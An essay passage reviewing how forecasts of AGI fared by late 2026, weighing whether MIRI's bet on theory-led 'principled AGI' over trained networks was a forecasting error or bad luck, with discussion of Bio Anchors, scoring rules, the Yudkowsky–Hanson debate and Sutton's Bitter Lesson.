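In 2017 MIRI started a large research programme that came close to the original idea of principled AGI. It looked for new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, and that would let people align AI with the goals its builders intend.

In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He and others still had some hope for the theory.

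The last two explanations would count against the assumption that a small team could succeed, while the first would count mainly against this team. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020, about fifteen times the Institute's annual budget in 2011, so lack of money is a less convincing excuse than it was earlier. But three years of work that began in 2017 can't show that theory was hopeless in 2008. MIRI also kept most of the research private, so outsiders can't judge which explanation is right or learn much from the failure.

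Soares gave slow progress as one reason for stopping. He argued that safety researchers work to a deadline, and that if their work is going slowly enough, they should switch to something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. Legg had raised the same problem in 2008. MIRI said it might now host a wider range of projects because it was less certain which approach was best. That would have brought it closer to Legg's proposal, though for safety research rather than AGI teams.

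A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the organisation's research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. A failed project can have been a good bet, but the people who made the bet are not the best judges of that.

MIRI then moved away from research as its main activity. In its January 2024 update, it put policy and communication first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It kept some technical research but no longer expected it to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage in the longer term and wanted it to do more technical work that could support regulation. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level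 catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research.

This is much closer to the public warnings that Dai had recommended in 2004 than to building a Friendly AI. MIRI said it changed course partly because it had less hope for a technical solution, and partly because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously after ChatGPT's release than it had expected. In 2008 the Institute had no system like ChatGPT to show them, so the same campaign would probably have achieved much less.

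## Forecasting error or bad luck

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are all large trained networks, and none came from the theory-led route the Singularity Institute bet on. A theory-led design could still overtake them, because nobody has built a machine that everyone accepts as AGI. But if AGI arrives in the next few years, it will almost certainly come from general methods.

### How the forecasts turned out

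Legg's most likely year, 2025, has passed. He now forecasts "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* (2025) describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He called it premature to declare that AGI already existed, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. After a run of scientific results in November, he raised his estimate to 65%, Inc. Russia reported.

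Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports his view that today's systems fall short because they do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information in long tasks, and still make basic mistakes in reasoning.

The table compares the main forecasts with the position in late 2026.

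| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ operations per second for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Graphics cards got there in about 2018 in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, and in about 2025 in ordinary arithmetic, at a higher price |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | Missed by a factor of about fifty |
| Kurzweil: brain scans will reveal the methods | Leading systems owe little to brain scans |
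| Kurzweil: a machine passes as human in 2029 | Not yet due |
| Legg: AGI most likely in 2025, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Most likely year missed, range still open |
| Moravec: robots start to rival human intelligence by 2050 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky: AGI will come from a theory of intelligence | No leading system fits |

Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, so the comparison in the first row is rough. Still, he was about right on hardware, and Kurzweil was much too optimistic.

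A trained network has also helped with a kind of discovery that forecasters thought especially hard to predict, such as Armstrong and Sotala's example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the company's system Claude. The proof is more than 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed independent technical checks a week later and the proof passed the main ones, but the institute that offers a million-dollar prize for the problem had not yet recognised it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the month's discoveries.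 A system that needs this help may fall short of AGI, but it is hard to argue that trained networks only repeat what people have already worked out.

### Why Bio Anchors came out too late

The most thorough forecast based on computing power, Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report, did not appear until 2020. Cotra made several guesses, most based on the brain, about how many operations it would take to train an AGI. She estimated how fast developers' effective computing power would grow by multiplying the growth in spending, in operations per dollar and in the efficiency of algorithms. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. By 2026 most forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

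In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the gap. Cotra's estimates implied that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%. A trillion-fold increase takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

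Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which measured how much less computing researchers needed each year to match a result from 2012. Later research found that progress on such easy tasks is much slower than at the frontier. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

So the forecast failed on the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said forecasters could not plot. He had also argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because the current methods would pay off quickly or because researchers would find new ones. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right. But Yudkowsky expected a shift so large that it would make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander finds no such shift by 2026. The extra knowledge went into training large networks more efficiently, which greatly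 affected the date but did not provide a theory of intelligence.

Part of Cotra's miss was bad luck, because the true rate could have turned out lower. But she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 median, which was too confident for a model with such a weak input. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness, and Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model used single values for uncertain quantities. Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra, but neither objection depended on knowing the outcome.

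### Tests for error and luck

The same reasoning can be applied to the forecasts of 2008 by asking four questions:

- Was the evidence that could have corrected the forecast already public?
- Did other people use that evidence to forecast better, for reasons that have held up?
- How much did the outcome depend on accidents that nobody could have foreseen?
- Did the evidence justify the confidence that the forecaster expressed?

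A forecaster can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, she may have picked the less likely outcome through no fault of her own but been far too confident in it.

### What overconfidence costs

The logarithmic score measures this. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened pays a penalty of

−ln p,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% pays nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. If general methods produce the first AGI, someone who gave that route 5% will pay 3.0, while someone who gave it 40% will pay only 0.92. The table treats the choice as one between general methods and everything else.

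| Probability given to general methods | Penalty if they come first | Penalty if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The forecasters at 40% and 60% disagreed about which way to bet, yet their penalties differ by only 0.41. The forecaster at 5% leaned the same way as the one at 40%, but her penalty is 2.1 higher, so most of it comes from her confidence.

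The score also gives people a reason to state what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% but announces 5% has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 0.05, or about 1.23. Announcing 40% lowers it to 0.67. Announcing 5% is better than announcing 40% only if the real chance is below about 18%, which is below the ideal forecaster's range of 19% to 89%.

Yudkowsky gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast exactly. *Artificial Addition*, read literally, gives general methods no chance, and the penalty for that is infinite. His chapter on global risk is compatible with a probability of about 25%, which would carry a penalty of 1.4.

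### What one outcome can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 5% of the events to which she assigns a 5% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A single event can't show whether she is. If general methods win, a person who gave them a 5% chance may have been badly wrong, or the estimate may have been right and the unlikely outcome happened.

If a well-calibrated person gives each of twenty events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, so a single surprise isn't evidence of overconfidence. Four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, and would be good evidence of it. But these figures hold only if the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI rarely are.

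Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

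Todd missed on several questions all because he doubted whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, so counting those misses separately would exaggerate what they show. The ranking also depends on the period. When progress speeds up, the most optimistic group will look best even if its members were optimistic because they were selling AI.

Picking out people whose forecasts came true creates a similar problem. Suppose that one forecaster in ten understands the subject and has a 60% chance of being right, while the other nine are guessing and each have a 20% chance. Out of a thousand forecasters, 60 who understand the subject and 180 who are guessing will be right, so three quarters of the successful ones will have been guessing. People also remember Legg's forecast partly because he later founded DeepMind, whereas few remember the equally confident enthusiasts for genetic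 algorithms. His reasons therefore have to be judged separately from the date he predicted.

### Whether people were wrong or unlucky

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* (2019), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has followed neural networks closely, asked whether he and nearly everyone else had been wrong to ignore them or "just unlucky". He usually trusts graphs of trends, but he could not remember any performance graph for neural networks that he should have believed.

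He argued that the field was trapped. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive networks on existing supercomputers years earlier, and the results would have justified spending more. But finding those techniques required many failed attempts, and nobody would pay for those on a supercomputer. Meanwhile, methods with built-in knowledge won the small-scale comparisons. Researchers with hardly any money could not run all the experiments they needed until a single graphics card was powerful enough. To outsiders, the field then seemed to succeed suddenly after decades of disappointment.

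Gwern thinks no alternate history could have avoided this, because earlier training methods would have made little difference without enough computing power to use them. He notes that researchers introduced residual networks, which let signals skip layers, in the 1980s without effect and reinvented them in 2015. He thinks the field had plenty of ideas but no way to tell which were good.

This explains well why most AI researchers ignored neural networks, and anyone who relied on their judgement was unlucky. It is a weaker excuse for a forecaster, because Moravec had described much of the trap in 1998. He pointed out that AI programs had run for thirty years on computers of about the same speed. Gwern replies, correctly, that believers in networks could not prove their case until it was too late, but a forecaster did not need proof to put the chance at 40% rather than 5%.

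Gwern also criticizes the successful forecasters. He has said that Legg alone got both the prospects and the timing of neural networks right, but partly for the wrong reasons. Legg's belief in growing computing power held up, but he also expected discoveries about the brain to supply the parts of an AGI, and most of DeepMind's neuroscience-inspired research has since been forgotten or abandoned. Gwern rates Moravec well too, but notes that he neglected the computing needed for training, overestimated progress in robotics and tended to expect things too early.

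Legg's later account leaves out the neuroscience. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) reports that he came to his view in 2001 after reading a book by Kurzweil, which convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He thought this would give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. This is a better argument than the one about the brain, and it describes what happened. But the reasons he wrote down in 2009 are better evidence of what he believed then than an account he gave in 2023. If he got the main idea from Kurzweil, their agreement should count as little more than one forecast.

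### The accident of graphics cards

Chip makers developed fast graphics cards because millions of people wanted to play video games. Neural networks, like games, happen to need many simple calculations done at once. The turning point for most researchers was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Hinton's group trained on graphics cards in about a week in 2012. If video games had never become popular, researchers would have had to wait for comparable hardware.

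If ordinary processors gave a tenth as much computing for the money as graphics cards, the same experiment would have become affordable roughly five years later without the cards (3.3 doublings at 18 months each). Five years is a large error in a forecast of the date, but it would have helped theorists only a little, because they would have needed decades to get there first. People could also have known about the cards in 2008, since Nvidia had already released software that let programmers use them for general calculation.

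Forecasters also faced a kind of luck that did not depend on history. Nobody in 2008 knew whether a network with billions of weights would learn general abilities or get stuck. The answer was already fixed, but nobody had run the experiment that would reveal it. This uncertainty matters more to the choice of route than the popularity of games does, and it is the best reason to excuse a forecaster who gave general methods less than even odds. It does not excuse certainty, because a forecaster who knows the experiment has not been run should allow for either result.

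### Garfinkel's charge of overconfidence

One forecast cannot show whether a person is overconfident, so Ben Garfinkel looked at several in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. At about twenty, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Institute also announced a programming language called Flare, which was supposed to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

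Garfinkel next discusses Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team that finds some deep insights, writes an AI in a basement with little computing power, and watches it improve itself until it transforms the world. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty factors of ten in a week, Yudkowsky said that did not sound right except for the very last stage. He suggested some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six factors of ten before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel thought even this was extreme and the reasons for it weak. One reason was that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte. That may show that a short program could produce a mind, but not that the program would need little computing power to run or learn.

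He called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He put the chance that he would have to correct something at about 50%. A reader of *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a repost on the forum LessWrong, asked why he hadn't chosen a fair sample. The objection is sound, because a list of someone's failures can't show how often he fails, though it can show that he has made the same mistake more than once.

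A fellow AI safety researcher replied that a mixed record is to be expected when someone breaks new ground, and that Yudkowsky had seen the importance of the subject long before others. Garfinkel answered that this makes him an original thinker, which is different from having reliable probabilities. Garfinkel's distinction is the one that matters for judging the 2008 forecast. The examples from 2001 are especially relevant because they concern the same subject and were visibly starting to fail by 2008.

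### 1a3orn's scorecard

A fairer method is to take one long text and score every prediction that has become testable. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn did this in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), using the book of the debate, which also includes material up to 2013.

| Yudkowsky's position | Whose view 1a3orn favours |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly |
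| AI systems cannot easily share what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| The right design matters more than accumulated human knowledge | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Simple designs will work across many subjects | Unclear, and Yudkowsky may not have predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better overall. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily AI groups could share improvements. Yudkowsky expected the many incompatible designs of 2008 to stay incompatible, while Hanson expected them to converge, as the designs of other technologies have. Most leading systems now use the same basic kind of network, so an improvement that one group publishes can help the others.

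The row on computing power is the most relevant to the bet. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a program about as intelligent as a person could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. But people who expected AGI to come that way would have been very surprised that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020.

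Hanson didn't foresee the success of neural networks either. He had praised Cyc and thought that copies of brains were slightly more likely to come first. His better predictions came from general economic reasoning about how technologies develop, and 1a3orn takes this as support for relying on ideas that have already made successful predictions. The scorecard has only a handful of predictions, many of them related, so it can support little more than a modest preference for Hanson's method. One reader commented that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue over whether it came true after the time for it has passed.

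Since 2023, the evidence on the main subject of the debate has also shifted toward Yudkowsky's view. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post of November 2026, Zvi reports that METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at nearly twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Several well-known forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research in 2027, though Zvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%. AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected, but this is happening in a large company with enormous computing resources, which is much closer to what Hanson described.

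### Yudkowsky's replies and concessions

Yudkowsky has said that some of the evidence favours him. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games. He took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge is less valuable than Hanson thought. 1a3orn accepts this as some evidence, but points out that the most general systems learn from a large share of everything people have written.

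He also argued that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was simpler and more general than Hanson's view allowed, and said he had told Hanson so. He recalled using the example that people can design cars although no part of the brain evolved for it. 1a3orn searched the book and could not find this example, though the book contains similar remarks about generality. Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere, but a forecaster's memory is poor evidence of what he predicted, given what Fischhoff and Beyth found about people who recalled their forecasts of Nixon's visits.

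Yudkowsky replied that recent progress has needed so much computing power because of researchers' limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. This may be true, but it does not justify a forecast about what researchers would do, because they had the same limitations in 2008.

Yudkowsky made his clearest concession in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he had not expected adding more layers to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach could. He agreed that his intuition had been wrong. Transformers did not exist in 2008, so he was conceding a later forecast. But he was still underestimating trained networks after much more evidence had appeared, which makes pure bad luck a less likely explanation of his earlier view.

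His defenders say he never denied that neural networks could work and was wrong only about the timing. Gwern, who followed the subject at the time, recalls how unimpressive they were in 2008, when even their most enthusiastic supporters could point to little more than wins in handwritten-digit recognition contests. This is a fair defence of expecting little from networks over the next few years. But the Institute's bet depended on theory succeeding before networks did, in a race that might last decades, so a mistake about when networks would succeed was also a mistake about which approach would succeed first.

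### The forecast, the safety claim and the decision

The forecast that AGI would come from a theory was somewhat wrong about the odds and far too confident. There was public evidence against near-certainty, including Moravec's account of learning replacing handwritten programs and the gains that language researchers got from more text. Moravec used some of this evidence well, and Legg, like him, relied on the growth in computing power. But no evidence was strong enough to show that general methods would win, and a careful person could have given theory slightly better odds than general methods. If Yudkowsky had given theory a 60% chance, its defeat would have been mostly bad luck. The tone of *Artificial Addition* implied much more confidence than that, and nothing known in 2008 supported such confidence.

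Nobody can yet test the claim that only principled AGI would be safe, because that would require at least one AGI built some other way and watched for long enough. Yudkowsky's premise that trained networks would be opaque has held up well, and people who study their inner workings still say they do not understand what the networks do. This supports the view that such systems are hard to trust, but it does not show that a theory-led design would have been safe, or that no amount of testing and training can make a network safe enough. Some commentators find language models more humanlike and more willing to simply answer questions than they had expected, which is weak evidence that training can produce something less alien than Yudkowsky feared.

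Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was overconfident here as well, because his early arguments relied on a sudden jump in ability and had other important gaps. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s, much less extreme than his writing suggested. No general trained system existed in 2008, so the evidence justified worry about opaque AGI but not the word "only".

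The decision to work on theory is the hardest to judge by results, because nobody knows what the alternative would have achieved. One commentator imagined a tiny organisation trying, from about 2010, to make scaled-up versions of that year's AI designs safe. Much of its work would probably have become irrelevant as the designs changed. It might have attracted talent and money that it could have redirected to neural networks once they began to succeed, or it might have been widely ridiculed by 2015 and discredited the subject. The success of general methods does not show which outcome was more likely.

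Accidents mattered more to the decision than to the forecast, because a small group that starts early gains a lot from an extra ten or twenty years even if the odds of each route barely change. The Institute could not have known in 2008 how much time it had.

The Institute had better evidence about whether a few people could turn a theory into a working AGI, because Yudkowsky had been forecasting this since 2001. By 2008 his early designs had produced no AGI and he considered the problem much harder, but he still thought a single competent group could solve it. An outsider who saw the same record would have had good reason to think the Institute's chance of solving it was very low.

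## The bitter lesson and research taste

The best-known lesson drawn from the success of general methods comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that, in the long run, general methods that use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had hoped their own understanding of a task would win.

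### Sutton's argument

Sutton blamed the same bias that affects small experiments: computing gets much cheaper over decades but hardly at all during one project, so researchers favour built-in knowledge. He summed up the consequences in four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
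3. In the long run, progress by this method levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computing through search and learning.

If the third observation were false, researchers could use both knowledge and computing power. Sutton conceded that the two need not conflict, but thought they do in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they choose. Built-in knowledge also complicates programs, making them harder to combine with general methods.

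The best evidence that human knowledge can hinder AI comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat that version 100 games to none.

### How much of the lesson was visible in 2008

Sutton's examples come from four fields, and the decisive results in two of them came after 2008.

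| Field | By the end of 2008 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program relying on search had beaten the world champion | A program that taught itself beat the best of the older ones in 2017 |
| Speech | Statistical methods had replaced most handwritten rules | Neural networks with many layers reduced errors further from about 2010 |
| Go | A program had beaten a professional who gave it nine stones | AlphaGo won without a handicap |
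| Vision | Networks read handwritten digits, but hand-designed features led on photographs | AlexNet beat the hand-designed features in 2012 |

The history of speech recognition is also more complicated than Sutton's version. He wrote that statistical methods won a DARPA-sponsored competition in the 1970s. But Harpy, the system that met DARPA's targets in 1976, combined large-scale search with a handmade network of grammar and pronunciations. Statistical methods did not clearly win until the 1980s.

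Sutton's essay leaves out a good example that was public by 2008. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and eventually played about as well as the best humans. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described AlphaGo as "merely a scaling up of that process", with an additional innovation in how it searched. But Tesauro's strongest versions also used handmade descriptions of the board, which improved their play, and IBM's chess machine had benefited from grandmasters' advice. Computing power had become more important, but human knowledge still seemed to help, so the evidence of 2008 supported Sutton's fourth observation much better than his third.

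How far could a forecaster have generalised? By 2008, learning or search had overtaken handwritten knowledge in chess, speech, reading print and translation. If a pattern has held in s out of n cases and one knows nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that it will hold in the next case as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Four successes out of four gives 5/6, or 83%. This is too generous because it counts only finished contests and leaves out common sense, planning and the recognition of objects in photographs. All four tasks also had a clear score, and a program could get plenty of examples or calculate the consequences of its moves. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that learning and search would take over other tasks of this kind as computing became cheaper. General intelligence did not look like such a task. Predicting text later provided both a score and a huge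 supply of examples, but few people in 2008 expected it to lead so far.

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern Branwen recalled reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s. He thought it ludicrous that a large enough computer would bring the right algorithm into existence, and he expected AGI well after 2050. He changed his mind gradually after 2012, as networks and data sets kept growing and people found new uses for the networks. Most of the evidence that persuaded him did not exist in 2008.

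### Whether the lesson condemns principled AGI

Sutton criticized building in knowledge of a task, or of how people believe they think. He wrote that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents. He wanted them to build in only methods that let a program find and capture this complexity itself.

This rules out much of what theorists had tried, including Cyc and Yudkowsky's five-level design of 2002. But Sutton did want people to look for a theory of learning. AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every possible program, has no built-in knowledge of any task and needs unlimited computing power. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped invent and TD-Gammon used, also comes from a mathematical theory. If a chess program using this method captures a piece and then raises its estimate of winning,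 it learns at once that the capture was good.

The bitter lesson still allows one kind of principled AGI, in which the builders know why the learning procedure works but don't know in detail what it has learned. That is less than the Singularity Institute wanted. To vouch for an AI's goals, its builders must understand at least the part of its contents that represents them, and Sutton thinks no simple theory will describe an AI's contents.

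Branwen takes this further. He suspects that intelligence is a search through many small programs, and that a capable mind is a huge collection of special solutions with no master algorithm behind them. If he is right, a very short theory of intelligence is true, but builders could not use it to work out what is inside any particular mind. Nobody has shown this. The success of large networks fits his view, but it would also fit if those networks had found a few general principles that people have not yet recognised.

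### Where the human work goes

A week after Sutton's essay, Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that Sutton had overlooked most of the human work in successful systems. The assumption that the same shape can appear anywhere in a picture had helped earlier networks read digits, and it was still built into the convolutional networks that had transformed computer vision. Making a network learn this from examples would waste a great deal of computing. People also design each network and collect and label its training data. Brooks thought that people build knowledge into a system just as much by choosing its data as by writing its program.

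His example was a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one network mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red in almost any light. The network had not learned to do this, even after training on tens of millions of images.

Brooks also objected to the resources required. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, whereas a brain runs on 20. Chips were improving more slowly, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He wanted researchers to compare all the resources that different approaches need, including human ingenuity, instead of counting only the kind of ingenuity that a method saves.

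Some of this now looks wrong. In 2020 a team at Google showed that transformers, with very little built-in knowledge of images, could match the best convolutional networks after training on about 300 million pictures. The expected shortage of computing did not stop progress either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, much faster than chips improved. Developers did this by spending more, so Brooks was right that the cost would shut most universities out. His point about training data has held up best.

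Sutton has since used a similar argument against language models. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computing power, but that they also build in lots of human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expects programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another case of the bitter lesson, in which methods built on human knowledge lose to more general ones.

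Patel proposed that developers could start with human text and then train the model further by trial and error. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into it. AlphaGo Zero supports his view. However, large language models trained further by trial and error now solve much harder mathematics problems than they could in 2019, and nobody has built a comparably general system that learns from experience alone.

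People have cited Sutton's essay as a reason to scale up language models, but Sutton cites the same history as a reason to expect their replacement. If two informed people can apply the lesson to the most important case of its time and reach opposite conclusions, it is not much use for choosing between projects. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy. He also admitted that he had always rooted for simple, general principles, so he was not a neutral judge of whether they had succeeded.

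### Better algorithms and more computing

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency, the input that Cotra underestimated, by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same result.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* cites about sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold for models that catch up with results others have already achieved. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay fixed.

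If computing grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows g-fold, the share of the combined growth that comes from efficiency is

ln g / (ln g + ln 4).

The share due to better methods is 25% for a 1.6-fold gain, 56% for a sixfold gain, and 75% for a sixtyfold gain. So the published figures are consistent with anything from a minor role to a dominant one. They also measure different things, and most include better training data as an improvement in algorithms.

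*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced the gains. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

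They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Suppose a transformer needs only C/f(C) operations to match an LSTM trained with C operations. If the LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the transformer's to C^(−β), then

f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α/β).

When β is larger than α, the transformer's advantage grows with computing. Ho reads the results as a 6.3-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the advantage by about 2.6.

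If the trends in the small experiments continue up to the scale of 2023's training runs, the switch from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times more efficient at that scale. A better balance between network size and the amount of training text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of nearly 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000 than the gain measured in the small experiments. But the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so this estimate extrapolates by a factor of more than 100,000, a stretch Ho calls heroic.

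Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that very few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect, and that better data outweighs most of them. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model design and one public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. However, small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text. Much of the work on design also served to stop large training runs from breaking down, which made more computing usable without making each operation more effective.

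These findings pose problems for both sides of the 2008 dispute. The transformer was an idea, and more computing would have achieved much less without it. But it was an idea about how to structure a learning system, and its advantage was much smaller at the scale a researcher with little money could test. The years of human work on training data fit Brooks's account better than Sutton's, in which methods learn everything on their own.

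*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working at large scale. If computing power had stopped growing in 2008, they might have found a different set of improvements. The record therefore shows which ideas succeeded as computing power grew, but not how far theory might have got without that growth.

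The balance may also be changing. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, sees the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

### Rules of research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are known, which problems and approaches deserve work. Researchers need it because they can't test everything. They learn it partly from published papers, which Branwen thinks are misleading because they usually attribute a discovery to deep insight when it came from trial and error with a lot of computing. A researcher who got lucky that way may assume that other laboratories succeed by thinking harder.

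Several rules seem to follow from the history of AI, but each would have helped in some real case and misled someone in another.

One way to judge a method is to ask what it would do with a thousand times the computing power. In 1995 this question would have favored TD-Gammon, which could improve by playing more games against itself, while handwritten backgammon rules would have gained almost nothing. The same question misled people after AlphaGo. Branwen recalls that many expected reinforcement learning to lead quickly to general systems, and that he thought he had been too optimistic when the big efforts stalled outside simulated games. A program can play millions of games, but it can't run a company a million times to see what works. Reinforcement learning later became useful as an addition to language models that had already learned from text. So a researcher also has to ask whether the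 method will have enough to learn from.

Simplicity was a good sign in a learning procedure, but it was a mistake to demand it of what the program learned. In his newsletter *2019 News*, Branwen wrote that critics had predicted for years that sheer size would stop working, and that researchers would have to turn to more elegant methods, such as Bayesian program synthesis, in which a computer writes small programs to explain what it observes. Someone who ignored elegance would have been readier to take the language model GPT-2 seriously that year, but might have missed the significance of AlphaGo Zero, which was both simpler and stronger than its predecessor. *Artificial Addition* encouraged people to expect simplicity in both the learning procedure and what the program learned.

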